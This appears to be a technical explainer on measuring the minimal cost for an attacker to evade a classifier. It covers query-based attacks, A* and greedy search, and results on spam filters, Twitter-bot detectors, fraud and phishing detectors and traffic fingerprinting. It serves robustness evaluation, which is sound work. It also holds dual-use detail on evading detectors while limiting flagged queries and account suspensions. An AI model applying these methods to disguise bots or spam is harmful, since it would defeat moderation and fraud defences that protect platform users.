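An attacker who doesn't know the weights can measure them with queries. The attacker moves the flagged input toward the accepted one by changing one feature at a time until the decision flips. The last feature changed must have a nonzero weight, so a binary search on it finds a point close to the boundary. From there, the attacker measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the decision, which gives its relative weight. Lowd and Meek prove that this method finds an evasion whose adversarial cost is within any chosen factor above 1 of the minimum, using polynomially many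 queries.

### Features that are only on or off

The one-feature attack fails for Boolean features because an attacker who has already added a word can't add it again to lower the score further. Even finding out which features matter becomes hard. A feature matters if changing it alone changes the decision for some input, and Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a feature matters is NP-complete.

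The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up exactly to a target. Suppose three features have weights of 3, 5 and 9, a fourth has a weight of 0.5, and the classifier flags totals above 12. The fourth feature matters because 3 + 9 = 12 isn't flagged, but adding 0.5 brings the total to 12.5, which is. If the threshold is 10, the fourth feature never matters, because no combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 10. Three numbers give eight combinations to check, and each additional number doubles the count.

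But a feature that matters only in a few rare combinations is seldom much use to an attacker. Lowd and Meek showed that if every change costs the same, an attacker can always find an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again with polynomially many queries. The algorithm starts with the accepted input and lists its differences from the input the attacker wants to send. It then tries to shorten the list by undoing one change or replacing two changes with a new one. It keeps a modification if the classifier still accepts the result, and stops when neither kind works.

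To see why this gives a factor of 2, suppose the score has to fall by 12 points and the minimum is two changes. At least one of those two must lower the score by 6 or more. Now suppose the algorithm's current list has five other changes, and undoing any one would get the input flagged. If every pair of the five lowered the score by at least 6, any four would lower it by at least 12 and the fifth would be unnecessary. So some pair must lower it by less than 6, and the algorithm can replace that pair with the single change that lowers it by 6 or more.

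The same reasoning applies to any list more than twice as long as the shortest one, once we set aside the changes that the two lists share. It assumes that every change has the same price. Otherwise, replacing two $1 changes with one $50 change would shorten the list but make the evasion more expensive.

### The spam experiment

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of this algorithm on two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum-entropy model (a form of logistic regression). They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages hand-labelled by their recipients, using almost 290,000 Boolean features. The simulated attacker could add or disguise words from one of three lists, at a cost of 1 per word. Lowd and Meek made 1,000 runs for each filter and list, and compared each result with the true minimum, which they could compute because they knew the weights.

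| Filter | Words the attacker could change | Median cost in words | Median cost ÷ minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 most common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
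| Maximum entropy | 1,000 most common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst evasion in any setting had an adversarial cost 1.5 times the minimum, within the proven factor of 2. Using a shorter word list cut the number of queries by about 90% and raised the median cost by only a few words, although against naive Bayes this was an increase of a third or more.

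The table leaves out failed runs. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum-entropy runs, the attacker never found a first feature that changed the decision. These attackers could swap only words in the body of the email, and other features sometimes outweighed those words. Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker could usually succeed by also changing the subject line or by starting from a different pair of emails, but they didn't test this. The results therefore show only that near-minimal evasions are easy to find once the attacker has found that first feature.

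### Convex classifiers

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the continuous case from linear models to classifiers whose flagged or accepted region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In a linear classifier, both regions are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a sphere around normal behaviour has a convex accepted region.

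Suppose the flagged region is convex and evasion has a weighted l1 cost. The inputs with cost at most C form an l1 ball with two corners for each feature, reached by increasing or decreasing that feature alone as far as C allows. Every other point in the ball is a weighted average of corners, so if the classifier flags every corner, it flags the whole ball and c* is greater than C. If it accepts any corner, c* is at most C. The attacker can therefore run a binary search on C.

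With 100 features, each step takes at most 200 queries. If the attacker knows that c* is between $1 and $1,000, ten steps narrow it down to within 1%, using at most 2,000 queries in total. Nelson and colleagues also give a version that uses fewer queries, and prove that any algorithm needs at least one query per feature in the worst case. Neither version requires mapping the classifier's boundary, which is much harder for convex regions in general.

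The l2 norm doesn't allow this shortcut because a round ball has no corners. Flagged answers at a set of points show only that the classifier flags the points between them, and parts of the ball bulge out beyond that region. Nelson and colleagues proved that for D features, finding an evasion within a factor k of the minimum l2 cost can take at least

(k²/(k² − 1))^((D − 2)/2)

queries. With 100 features, this is about 1.3 million for a factor of 2 and about 10³⁷ for a factor of 1.1. An l-infinity ball has corners, but 2^D of them, and the number of queries is again exponential in the worst case for any factor below 2.

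If the accepted region is convex instead, the lowest-cost accepted point may lie between the corners of the l1 ball. Nelson and colleagues sample random points from the accepted region and repeatedly cut away the parts where the cost is too high. This method works for every lp norm with p of at least 1, but the number of queries grows roughly as D⁵. For 100 features, that is about ten billion queries, before constants and logarithmic factors.

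Nelson and colleagues have efficient methods for both cases only under the l1 norm. This is bad for defenders, because a weighted l1 cost is also the norm-like measure that best describes an attacker for whom each change adds separately to the total cost.

The theory assumes real-valued features and an attacker who can submit any point. With tabular data, a corner might be an account with 2.7 replies or two posting methods at once, which nobody can submit. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real queries must be legitimate objects, such as emails, and that attackers may not know all the features. They intend the algorithms mainly for analysts who want to understand their own filters.

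### What the queries cost

Counting queries treats them all alike, but a query that the classifier flags can cost an attacker much more than one it accepts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give the example of someone trying to get forbidden images past a social network's filter. The network simply posts the images that pass, but it may suspend an account that keeps uploading images that don't. They write the cost of a search as

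all queries × base price + flagged queries × extra price for being flagged

In a study of five existing attacks on an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries would have been flagged. Two of the attacks spend most of their queries on binary searches for the boundary, and more than half of those search queries were flagged. An attacker can instead start from an accepted image and move towards the flagged side in small steps, stopping as soon as a query is flagged. Finding the boundary among 1,000 positions takes about 10 queries by binary search, of which about 5 are flagged. Small steps can take up to 1,000 queries, but only one of them is flagged.

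With methods like this, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. One l2 attack reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made at least 350 times as many accepted ones, which is worthwhile only if avoiding one flagged query justifies making about 1,000 more accepted ones.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) show in *Rewriting the Budget* that accepted queries can use up more of an attacker's accounts than flagged ones. They assume that X, the social network, suspends an account after 10 violations and allows 2,400 posts a day, and that the attacker opens a new account at either limit. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million accepted ones then uses up 10 accounts on the flagged queries and about 400 on the accepted ones. Their search weights the two kinds of query differently. If a flagged query counts nine times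 as much as an accepted one, the search tests a point a tenth of the way from the accepted end of the interval, where binary search would test the middle. In some settings their methods improved on earlier attacks by up to 40%.

Even the reduced numbers may be too high for an attacker who must stay unnoticed. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. All of these experiments used images, but the problem is probably at least as serious for Lowd and Meek's spammer. In the basic version of their algorithm, each accepted query shortens the list of changes, so if a spammer sends 9,000 queries to shorten a list of a few hundred words, most of the queries must be flagged.

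The cost c* covers only the final change. Searching for that change costs extra, which matters most to attackers with few inputs to disguise. Suppose the owner of the bot account doesn't know the detector's weights and loses 20 test accounts, worth $1 each, before finding the $11 evasion. The search raises the total cost for a single account from $11 to $31, but adds only 2 cents per account if the owner has a thousand identical ones. The operator can make the owner pay for another search by changing the detector enough that the old evasion stops working. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting total and flagged queries separately, so that readers can apply their own prices.

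### Can a defender rely on hardness?

An attacker may be able to avoid most of the searching by copying the classifier. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, point out that the defender must have had an efficient way to learn the classifier. An attacker who collects enough of its decisions can use the same learning algorithm to make a close copy, then look for evasions on the copy without querying the original.

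Their proof guarantees only that the copy agrees with the original on nearly all typical inputs. Evasions may not be typical, so an attacker would still have to test them on the real classifier. Vorobeychik and Li also found that a defender can make copying less accurate by switching at random between two classifiers. But this works only to the extent that the two classifiers disagree, and the advantage faded when the researchers trained both on more data.

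Theoretical work has also examined whether computational hardness could protect a classifier. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) gives a largely negative answer by proving that polynomial-time evasion attacks exist when features are statistically independent and distance is the number of changed features. Columns in real tables are rarely independent, so the result doesn't settle the matter for fraud or bot detection. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) notes that this result leaves other kinds of data and other distances open. It proposes a definition modelled on cryptography, under which a classifier is robust if no attacker with limited computing power can cause errors much more often than some base rate.

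The NP-hardness results here show only that some cases are hard, whereas cryptography relies on problems that are hard in nearly every case. The results also concern the exact minimum, but a spammer who changes 12 words when 11 would have been enough still gets the message through. Worst-case hardness therefore offers little protection when near-minimal evasions are easy to find.

Hardness is a bigger obstacle for the evaluator, who wants to know that no evasion has a lower cost. If Lowd and Meek's algorithm stops at an evasion that changes 20 words, the factor of 2 guarantees only that c* is between 10 and 20. Finding c* itself requires an exact method, such as a search through the graph of possible changes, and its running time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

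## How can the minimal cost be computed with a guarantee?

Proving that an evasion has the lowest cost requires ruling out every lower-cost one. Checking every possible record is infeasible even for a modest table. With 14 features of 20 values each, there are 20^14 records, or about 1.6 × 10^18, and a computer checking a billion per second would need 52 years. Kulynych and colleagues avoid most of this work by representing the attacker's options as a network of changes, each with a cost, and searching it in order of total cost. The search covers only records that cost no more to reach than the lowest-cost evasion, and a good estimate of the remaining cost lets it skip many of those too.

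### The transformation graph

In a transformation graph, each point is a feasible record and each link is a single change with a price. The bot account starts with no replies and posts through automation software. Three links lead from this starting point: adding one reply for $2, switching to a browser for $3 and switching to mobile for $9. Each leads to another account with links of its own. A route through the graph is a series of changes, and its cost is the sum of their prices. The minimal adversarial cost, c*, is the cost of the cheapest route from the starting record to any record that gets the wanted decision.

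The graph limits the search to records and changes that the rules of the data allow. It has no point for an account with half a reply or two posting methods, so the search can't return such an account. In the loan example, a single link can represent both lowering the loan amount and recalculating the monthly instalment, so every record the search reaches obeys the equation that relates the two. Links also have a direction, so if attackers can buy replies but can't delete them, the links for replies run only from fewer to more.

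Prices can follow patterns that no norm can express. For example, an extra link that adds ten replies for $15 would represent a bulk discount. In their Twitter experiment, Kulynych and colleagues linked only neighbouring brackets, at a cost of 2 per link. The cost of a route is therefore twice the number of changes, so moving up five brackets costs 10.

The cost of a link can depend only on the two records it joins, not on how the attacker reached the first one. For example, if a ghost-writer charges less after a customer's tenth purchase, the evaluator has to store the number of purchases in each point, which makes the graph larger.

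The evaluator supplies the starting record and a rule that lists the possible next changes, and the program generates records as it reaches them, so nobody has to build the whole graph in advance. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael defined graphs this way in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968), which introduced A*, the search algorithm that Kulynych and colleagues use.

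The dynamic program of Dalvi and colleagues also finds an exact minimum, but only if each feature contributes separately to the score and the cost of changing it doesn't depend on the other features. Graph search requires neither condition.

### Uniform-cost search

The simplest exact method visits records in order of cost:

1. Put the starting record on a list of open records, with a cost of 0.
2. Take the open record with the lowest cost off the list.
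3. If that record gets the wanted decision, stop. Its cost is c*.
4. Otherwise, generate every record that is one change away. The cost of each is the cost of the current record plus the price of the change. Add it to the list unless the search has already reached it for the same cost or less, and go back to step 2.

Researchers call step 4 "expanding" a record. No change has a negative cost, so a record generated later can't cost less than the one just taken off the list. When the first evasion comes off the list, the search has therefore checked every record that costs less.

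The search can't stop as soon as it generates an evasion, because cheaper records may still be unchecked. On the bot account, the fourth record to come off the list has two replies and automation, at a cost of $4. Switching it to mobile adds $9 and gives an evasion for $13, but many cheaper records are still unchecked at that point. The search expands 11 flagged accounts, costing from $0 to $10, before it takes an evasion off the list. That evasion is the browser account with four replies, which costs $11.

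Uniform-cost search works well when the minimal cost of evasion is low. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, used it on websites described by 30 features, each of which looks suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Attackers could only make features look more legitimate. A change that takes up to a day costs 1 unit, and one that takes several weeks costs 4. There are 3^30 possible records, or about 2 × 10^14, but the median search took 0.3 seconds.

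The searches were short because the median minimal cost was just 2 units for all four types of model that Allagan and colleagues tested. Each change costs at least 1 unit, so at most 496 records lie within 2 units of any starting point. The search uses only the classifier's decisions, so it gave exact minima for random forests and boosted trees as well as for logistic regression.

With all 30 features, a greedy search limited to 50, 100 or 500 queries overstated by at most 8 percentage points the share of phishing sites that withstood a budget of 2, compared with the share calculated from these minima. The gap narrowed quickly as the search made more queries.

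The exact search slows down quickly as the minimal cost rises. Suppose an attacker pays $1 for each one-step increase in any of 14 features. The attacker can reach only 120 records for $2 or less, but almost two million for $10 or less.

### A*: adding an estimate of the remaining cost

Uniform-cost search takes no account of how close a record is to evading the classifier. An account that has cost $8 and is still far from the threshold comes off the list before one that has cost $9 and needs only one more reply. A* corrects this by choosing the open record with the lowest total:

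total(v) = g(v) + h(v)

Here g(v) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the starting record to v, and h(v) is an estimate of the remaining cost from v to an evasion. The rest of the procedure stays the same, and uniform-cost search is the special case where h(v) = 0 for every v.

The answer is exact if the estimate is admissible, meaning it is never higher than the true remaining cost. Hart and colleagues give the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities. The straight-line distance is an admissible estimate because no road can be shorter.

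For the bot detector, we can estimate the remaining cost from the price list. Each dollar lowers the score by at most a third of a point, the rate for switching to a browser, so an account with a score of s needs at least another 3s dollars. The first estimate, for a score of 3, is 3 × 3 = $9.

The table shows each record as A* takes it off the list. If two totals are equal, an evasion goes first.

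| Record taken | Cost so far | Score | Estimated remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, no replies | $0 | 3 | $9 | $9 |
| Browser, no replies | $3 | 2 | $6 | $9 |
| Automation, one reply | $2 | 2.5 | $7.50 | $9.50 |
| Browser, one reply | $5 | 1.5 | $4.50 | $9.50 |
| Automation, two replies | $4 | 2 | $6 | $10 |
| Browser, two replies | $7 | 1 | $3 | $10 |
| Automation, three replies | $6 | 1.5 | $4.50 | $10.50 |
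| Browser, three replies | $9 | 0.5 | $1.50 | $10.50 |
| Browser, four replies | $11 | 0 | $0 | $11 |

The search ends at $11 because every record still open has a total of at least $11. For example, the mobile account with no replies has already cost $9 and needs at least $3 more, so A* never expands it.

To see why A* can't stop too early, suppose it is about to accept an evasion that costs more than c*. The cheapest route must then contain an open record n that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. (The starting record is on that route, and expanding any record on the route puts the next one on the list.) The estimate for n is no higher than the true remaining cost, so

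g(n) + h(n) ≤ c*

This total is lower than the cost of the evasion the search is about to accept, so A* would have taken n first. By the same argument, the lowest total on the list is a lower bound on c* at every stage. An evaluator who ran out of time after the sixth record in the table could still report that evasion costs at least $10.50.

A* expanded eight flagged accounts, compared with 11 for uniform-cost search. The saving is small because the estimate is loose. It counts $3 for every remaining point, but only the switch to a browser is that cheap, and the owner can benefit from it only once. Removing a point through replies costs $4, which is $1 more. A better estimate is therefore 4s − 1 dollars for an automation account and 4s dollars for the others. This estimate is $11 at the start, and with it A* expands only five flagged accounts, provided it breaks ties by taking the record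 with the lowest estimate.

Hart and colleagues also proved that A* expands as few records as possible for a given estimate if that estimate is consistent, meaning that it never falls by more than the cost of the link between two records. As far as the estimate shows, a record with a total below c* might be one change away from an evasion whose total is also below c*, so any method that guarantees the minimum has to expand that record too.

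If the estimate is admissible but not consistent, A* still finds the minimum. However, *Anytime Heuristic Search* (Hansen and Zhou, 2011) explains that A* may then find a lower-cost route to a record it has already expanded, and has to put that record back on the list.

### The distance to the boundary as an estimate

A real detector may have hundreds of weights, so the evaluator needs a systematic way to produce estimates. Kulynych and colleagues use r(x), the distance from a record to the decision boundary, calculated as if the attacker could set every feature to any number. This distance is easier to compute than c* because it ignores the rules of the data.

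To prove that r(x) is admissible, suppose that the price of each link is the distance between the two records it joins, under some norm. Let x* be any evasion that the attacker can reach from x, by a route through v₁, v₂ and so on up to vₖ. Then

r(x) ≤ ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ‖x − v₁‖ + ‖v₁ − v₂‖ + … + ‖vₖ − x*‖ = cost of the route

The left inequality holds because r(x) is the distance to the nearest evasion in a larger space, which contains x* and also every impossible record, and adding candidates can only lower a minimum. The other inequality is the triangle inequality, by which a detour is never shorter than a straight line. Since r(x) is no higher than the cost of any route to any evasion, it is no higher than c*. Once a record gets the wanted decision, its estimate is 0.

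The proof holds for every norm, including weighted norms, which let the evaluator give features different weights. It also holds if some links cost more than the distance they cover, since that only raises the cost of the route, but it fails if a link costs less. For example, if replies have a weight of $2 each but a link adds ten replies for $15, the estimate can be too high, and the evaluator has to lower the weight to $1.50.

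For a linear classifier with the score f(x) = w·x + b and a threshold of 0, the distance has a simple formula:

r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the lp norm that measures the attacker's changes. It is the largest absolute weight for l1 changes, the l2 norm of the weights for l2 changes, and the sum of the absolute weights for l-infinity changes. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the formula for every p from 1 to infinity by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary.

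The formula follows from Hölder's inequality. A change Δ alters the score by w·Δ, and by the inequality |w·Δ| is at most ‖w‖q × ‖Δ‖p. To bring the score to 0, the attacker has to alter it by |f(x)|, so ‖Δ‖p must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖q. A change of exactly this size in the best direction brings the score to 0.

In the bot detector, the score is 3 and the largest weight (for mobile) has size 2, so the l1 distance to the boundary is 3/2 = 1.5. The smallest real evasion in l1, two replies and a switch to mobile, has size 4. The $9 estimate comes from the same formula with each weight divided by its price. This is also Lowd and Meek's formula for the minimal cost with continuous features, and it gives a lower bound for discrete ones.

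Non-linear models rarely have such a formula, but exact methods exist for some of them. For example, *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna and Emine, 2026) compares exact solvers for combinations of decision trees.

### Trading exactness for speed

If A* takes too long, the evaluator can multiply the estimate by a weight greater than 1. Kulynych and colleagues write this weight as ε, though it has nothing to do with the attacker's budget:

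weighted total(v) = g(v) + ε × h(v)

The search now favours records that seem close to an evasion, even if they have already cost a lot. It usually finishes sooner, but the evasion it finds may not be the cheapest. Its cost, C, is still at most ε times the minimum. As before, the list always contains a record n on the cheapest route, reached at the lowest possible cost, and

g(n) + ε × h(n) ≤ ε × (g(n) + h(n)) ≤ ε × c*

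The search takes the lowest weighted total first, so the evasion it finds has a cost C of at most ε × c*. A single weighted search therefore gives both an upper bound on c*, C, and a proven lower bound, C/ε.

With a weight of 3 and the estimate of $3 a point, the search on the bot account tries mobile first, because its weighted total of 9 + 3 × 3 = 18 is lower than the totals for a browser (21) and a reply (24.5). It then adds two replies and returns the $13 evasion after expanding only three flagged accounts. This guarantees that c* is at least 13/3, or about $4.33.

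This bound is poor because the estimate for the starting record already showed that evasion costs at least $9. Hansen and Zhou describe a better bound, the lowest unweighted total among the records still open. Here it is also $9, for the browser account with no replies, so the minimum lies between $9 and $13.

The evaluator can also keep the search running. In Hansen and Zhou's method, the program keeps the best evasion found so far and discards any record whose unweighted total is at least as high. Each better evasion lowers the upper bound, and the lower bound rises as the program works through the list. When the list is empty, the best evasion found is the minimum. For the bot account, the program finds the $11 evasion after expanding seven flagged accounts and expands three more to prove that it is the cheapest. Ordinary A* needs only eight expansions instead of ten, but this method has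 a usable answer after the first three.

Weighted search usually finds solutions much closer to the minimal cost than its guarantee requires. Holte, Majadas and colleagues (2019), in *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)*, ran it on 568 standard planning problems with weights from 1.2 to 16. With five of the six kinds of estimate they tried, the median solution had exactly the minimal cost at every weight. Every combination of weight and estimate could solve these problems within half an hour, so harder ones may behave differently. On two puzzles and a vehicle-routing problem, the median solution cost more than the minimum at weights of 2 and above.

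### The Twitter-bot experiment

In 2018, Kulynych and colleagues ran these searches on their logistic regression, which detected Twitter bots with 88% accuracy. They trained it on 1,160 accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers and tested it on another 129, of which it classified 41 as bots. Each change either moved a numeric feature to a neighbouring bracket, or added or removed one of six kinds of app used for posting.

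The minimum averaged 2.2 changes, with a standard deviation of 1.6. One account got past the detector by no longer posting through apps in the "other" category and moving up one bracket in number of favourites. This raised the model's estimated probability that the account was human from 12% to 54%.

An attacker may want a margin of safety, so Kulynych and colleagues also looked for evasions that raised the model's probability of "human" to at least 75%. Logistic regression turns a score of s into a bot probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the attacker has to push the score down to about −1.1 instead of 0. Reaching that score took 3.9 changes on average.

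For the basic evasions, A* expanded up to 32 times fewer records than uniform-cost search. For the high-confidence evasions, it expanded 2 to 31 times fewer, although these searches took up to 100 times as long as the basic ones. Uniform-cost search sometimes finished sooner despite expanding more records, which Kulynych and colleagues attribute to their Python code.

The choice of norm for the estimate mattered a lot because it affects how much of the remaining cost the estimate captures. It doesn't affect which evasion is cheapest, since every change costs the same under each norm.

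| Norm | Cost of one change | Average estimate | Estimate, in changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| l2 | 1.41 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| l-infinity | 1 | 0.059 | 0.06 |

The l-infinity estimate is so small compared with the cost of a change that A* often has to expand every record at one cost before moving on to the next cost, much as uniform-cost search does. The l2 estimate has the same problem to a lesser degree. With either norm, A* expanded fewer records than uniform-cost search but took about as long, because computing the estimates used up the time saved. The l1 estimate consistently did better.

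The real minimum exceeded the continuous l1 distance by a factor of up to 26 for basic evasions and up to 486 for high-confidence ones. Both figures are maxima, so they don't show the gap for a typical account. The continuous distance averaged 2.18, while 2.2 changes amount to an l1 distance of 4.4, so the usual gap for basic evasions was probably closer to a factor of two.

The ratio can be very large when an account is barely on the wrong side of the boundary. Its continuous distance is then close to 0, but the attacker still has to make at least one whole change, at a cost of 2. For example, a distance of 0.077 gives a ratio of 2/0.077, or about 26.

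Weighting the estimate by 5 cut the search's running time by a factor of about 1,000. At weights of 2, 3, 5 and 10, every basic evasion found still had the minimal cost. A few high-confidence evasions cost more than the minimum, but at most 1.2 times as much. Kulynych and colleagues conclude that weighting can make the search much faster in this setting with no downside.

But they knew these evasions were minimal only because they had also run the exact search. Suppose a weighted search with ε = 5 finds an evasion with four changes. This guarantees that the minimum is at least 4/5 of a change, which rounds up to 1. But the account already needed at least one change, because the detector had flagged it. With ε = 2, the same evasion would prove that at least two changes are necessary. For accounts this easy to disguise, a large weight is useful for finding evasions but proves almost nothing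 about robustness.

Hill climbing, which keeps only the best-scoring record at each step and never backtracks, did about as well as weighted search with ε = 10. It used far less memory because A* stores every record it generates. However, hill climbing gives no lower bound on the minimal cost.

### What exactly the search proves

When A* finishes, it has proved that no evasion costs less than c* for the given model, input, permitted changes and costs of those changes. The proof covers every combination of permitted changes in every order, so it holds even against an attacker who knows all the model's weights.

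The result applies only to the model and the input that the evaluator searched. If the operator retrains the bot detector and the credit for posting through a browser rises from 1 point to 1.5, three replies and a browser are enough to evade it, and c* falls from $11 to $9. A different account can also have a different minimal cost. An account that starts with four replies has a score of 1, so its owner can evade the original detector by switching to a browser for $3. To support a claim about the detector as a whole, the evaluator needs to search separately for each test account, and the results describe other accounts only as well as the test accounts represent them.

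A graph can include only some of a numeric feature's possible values, so Kireev and colleagues restrict continuous features to a grid. They warn that a coarse grid makes the search easier but can miss lower-cost evasions between its points. If a fraudster has to lower a payment by $13 and the grid moves in steps of $10, the search will return the cost of lowering it by $20. The search therefore finds the exact minimum over the grid, which is only an upper bound on the fraudster's true minimal cost.

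If the graph is finite, a search can also prove that no evasion exists by checking every record it can reach. An owner can in principle keep buying replies forever, so the evaluator has to cap the number of replies or the total cost. Allagan and colleagues capped the cost at 18 units and recorded the minimum as infinite if the search found nothing, but an infinite entry proves only that any evasion costs more than 18 units.

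The guarantee also depends on what the evaluator enters. To use trickster, the Python library for these attacks, the evaluator supplies one function that lists the permitted changes and their costs, and another that recognises the wanted decision. The library then returns the cheapest evasion and its cost, but it cannot check the list against what attackers do. If the evaluator leaves out the switch to a browser, A* will correctly find that six replies are the cheapest listed evasion and report a minimum of $12, although a real attacker could get past the detector for $11.

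## What can be known when the exact minimum is out of reach?

Exact search becomes impractical when the cheapest evasion takes many changes, or when nobody has a good estimate of the remaining cost. The evaluator can still put c* between two numbers:

lower bound ≤ c* ≤ upper bound

As in the first bot example, any evasion gives an upper bound on the minimum cost, while a lower bound needs a proof, called a certificate, that no cheaper evasion exists. Only the lower bound supports a claim of security, because an attack that gets a payment past a fraud detector for $14 shows that a fraudster needs to spend at most $14.

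Bounds on individual costs also give bounds on robust accuracy. Suppose a detector misses one of five bot accounts from the start, and the costs of disguising the other four are exactly $4, between $3 and $9, between $6 and $20, and between $12 and $15. With a budget of $10, an attacker can disguise the first two of these four, might be able to disguise the third, and cannot disguise the fourth. Robust accuracy is therefore between 20% and 40%. An evaluator who only runs attacks would report the upper bound, 40%.

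### Greedy search

To find evasions, Kireev and colleagues' program tries every permitted single change, divides the resulting improvement in the classifier's score by the change's cost, and makes the change with the highest ratio. It repeats this until the decision flips or the budget runs out.

This can overpay because changes come in whole units, as in the earlier example, where the attacker pays $18 although the $10 change alone was enough. The evaluator can catch this mistake by trying to undo each change at the end, but no such check guarantees the minimum. Even Lowd and Meek's factor-of-two bound holds only when every change costs the same.

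Kireev and colleagues compared greedy search with exact uniform-cost search on card payments to measure how far greedy evasions exceed the minimal cost. For TabNet, a neural network for tables, the cost of greedy evasions was on average 1.03 times the minimum. Across all three types of model, the average ratio was 1.80 and the median was 1, so at least half of the evasions had the minimal cost, though a few had more than 100 times that cost.

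The attacker in this experiment could change only the device ($0.10), the email domain ($0.20) and the payment card ($20). Changing both the device and the email domain costs $0.30, so the worst cases are presumably payments for which the greedy search changed the card when a cheaper change would have worked. This can happen with a non-linear model if, for example, changing the device looks best at first but stops a change of email domain from working. An evaluator who treated the greedy result as the minimum would then report about $20 when the actual minimum is $0.20.

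Widening the search to keep the 100 best candidates at each step instead of one changed the success rate by less than 0.1 percentage points at budgets of $10 and $30, and took more than five times as long per success.

The comparison was possible only because exact search is easy with three changeable features. It is weak evidence about harder problems, such as the home loans with 28 changeable features.

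### Hiding website visits

In 2018, Kulynych and colleagues used greedy search to hide website visits by adding dummy packets to encrypted traffic, a problem for which they had no exact method. They attacked a classifier that a censor might use, which recognised visits to monitored websites with 97.8% accuracy. The visitor is the evader, and each dummy packet costs 1 unit.

The classifier uses the total numbers of incoming and outgoing packets and 100 interpolated running counts, rather than the packets themselves. The distance between two such feature sets has no simple relation to the number of added packets, so the researchers had no admissible estimate for A*. They instead used hill climbing, always making the insertion that most improved the classifier's score.

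Hill climbing hid all 577 recordings tested, which averaged 1,750 packets each. It added 12 packets on average and at most 52. Existing defences added up to 3,000 packets, and all but one succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time.

This result is useful to the visitor, who only needs an evasion that works and adds few packets. But the experiment doesn't show that 12 packets are necessary. Kulynych and colleagues call their result a tight upper bound, but their only lower bound is the obvious one that a recognised recording needs at least one extra packet.

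They also tried two other ways to get upper bounds for non-linear models. The first replaces the model with a linear approximation at each record and uses the distance formula for linear models as the estimate in A*. This estimate can be too high, so A* loses its guarantee. Even so, an exact search confirmed that every evasion A* found this way against one non-linear bot detector was minimal.

The second approach is to find evasions of a simple model and try them on a more complicated one. The minimum-cost evasions of the logistic regression also fooled four other bot detectors 38% to 74% of the time. Evasions that the logistic regression classified as human with at least 75% confidence fooled them 84% to 100% of the time. Each success gives an upper bound on the complicated model's minimum cost, but the simple model's minimum isn't a lower bound, because the complicated model may have a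 lower-cost evasion.

### A greedy guarantee for categories

Greedy search has a well-known guarantee for problems with diminishing returns, where a change never helps more later than it would have earlier. *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to attacks on categorical data. The attacker may change only a limited number of features and tries to raise the margin, the classifier's score for the highest-scoring wrong class minus its score for the right one. The attack succeeds when the margin reaches 0.

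Let the shortfall be the distance by which the margin still falls below 0, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their guarantee is

shortfall after greedy search ≤ e^(−γ) + (1 − e^(−γ)) × smallest possible shortfall

The number γ, which is at most 1, measures how close the problem is to having diminishing returns. Suppose γ is 1 and an evasion within the limit would bring the margin exactly to 0. The smallest possible shortfall is then 0, but the guarantee allows greedy search to stop with a shortfall of e^(−1), or about 0.37, so the search may fail even though an evasion exists. The guarantee limits how far the margin is from the best possible one, but it doesn't limit the cost of the evasion.

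The guarantee also requires the classifier's score to change smoothly, which rules out decision trees because their scores jump at each threshold. Earlier guarantees were narrower still because they held only for classifiers without negative parameters, a condition that Orsini and colleagues consider unrealistic.

The search also takes many queries, because it reconsiders every combination of the features it has already picked. With 20 features of five values each, the first step takes 100 queries and the tenth takes 28,160. Orsini and colleagues offer two versions that need fewer queries. One considers only a random sample of features at each step and has a weaker guarantee.

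### Exact answers for tree ensembles

An evaluator can often find c* exactly for tree ensembles, such as random forests and XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an account has fewer than three replies, and ends at a leaf with a score. Moving a feature's value within the range between two neighbouring thresholds doesn't change the total, so the attacker has only a limited number of distinct options for each feature.

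Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver minimises a weighted sum under linear conditions and some variables must be whole numbers.

Suppose a bot detector has two trees and flags accounts whose total score is above 0. The first tree gives 2 points to accounts with fewer than three replies and −1 to all others. The second gives 2 points to accounts that post through automation software and have fewer than five replies, and −1 to all others. An account with no replies that uses automation scores 4. As before, a reply costs $2, a switch to a browser $3 and a switch to mobile $9.

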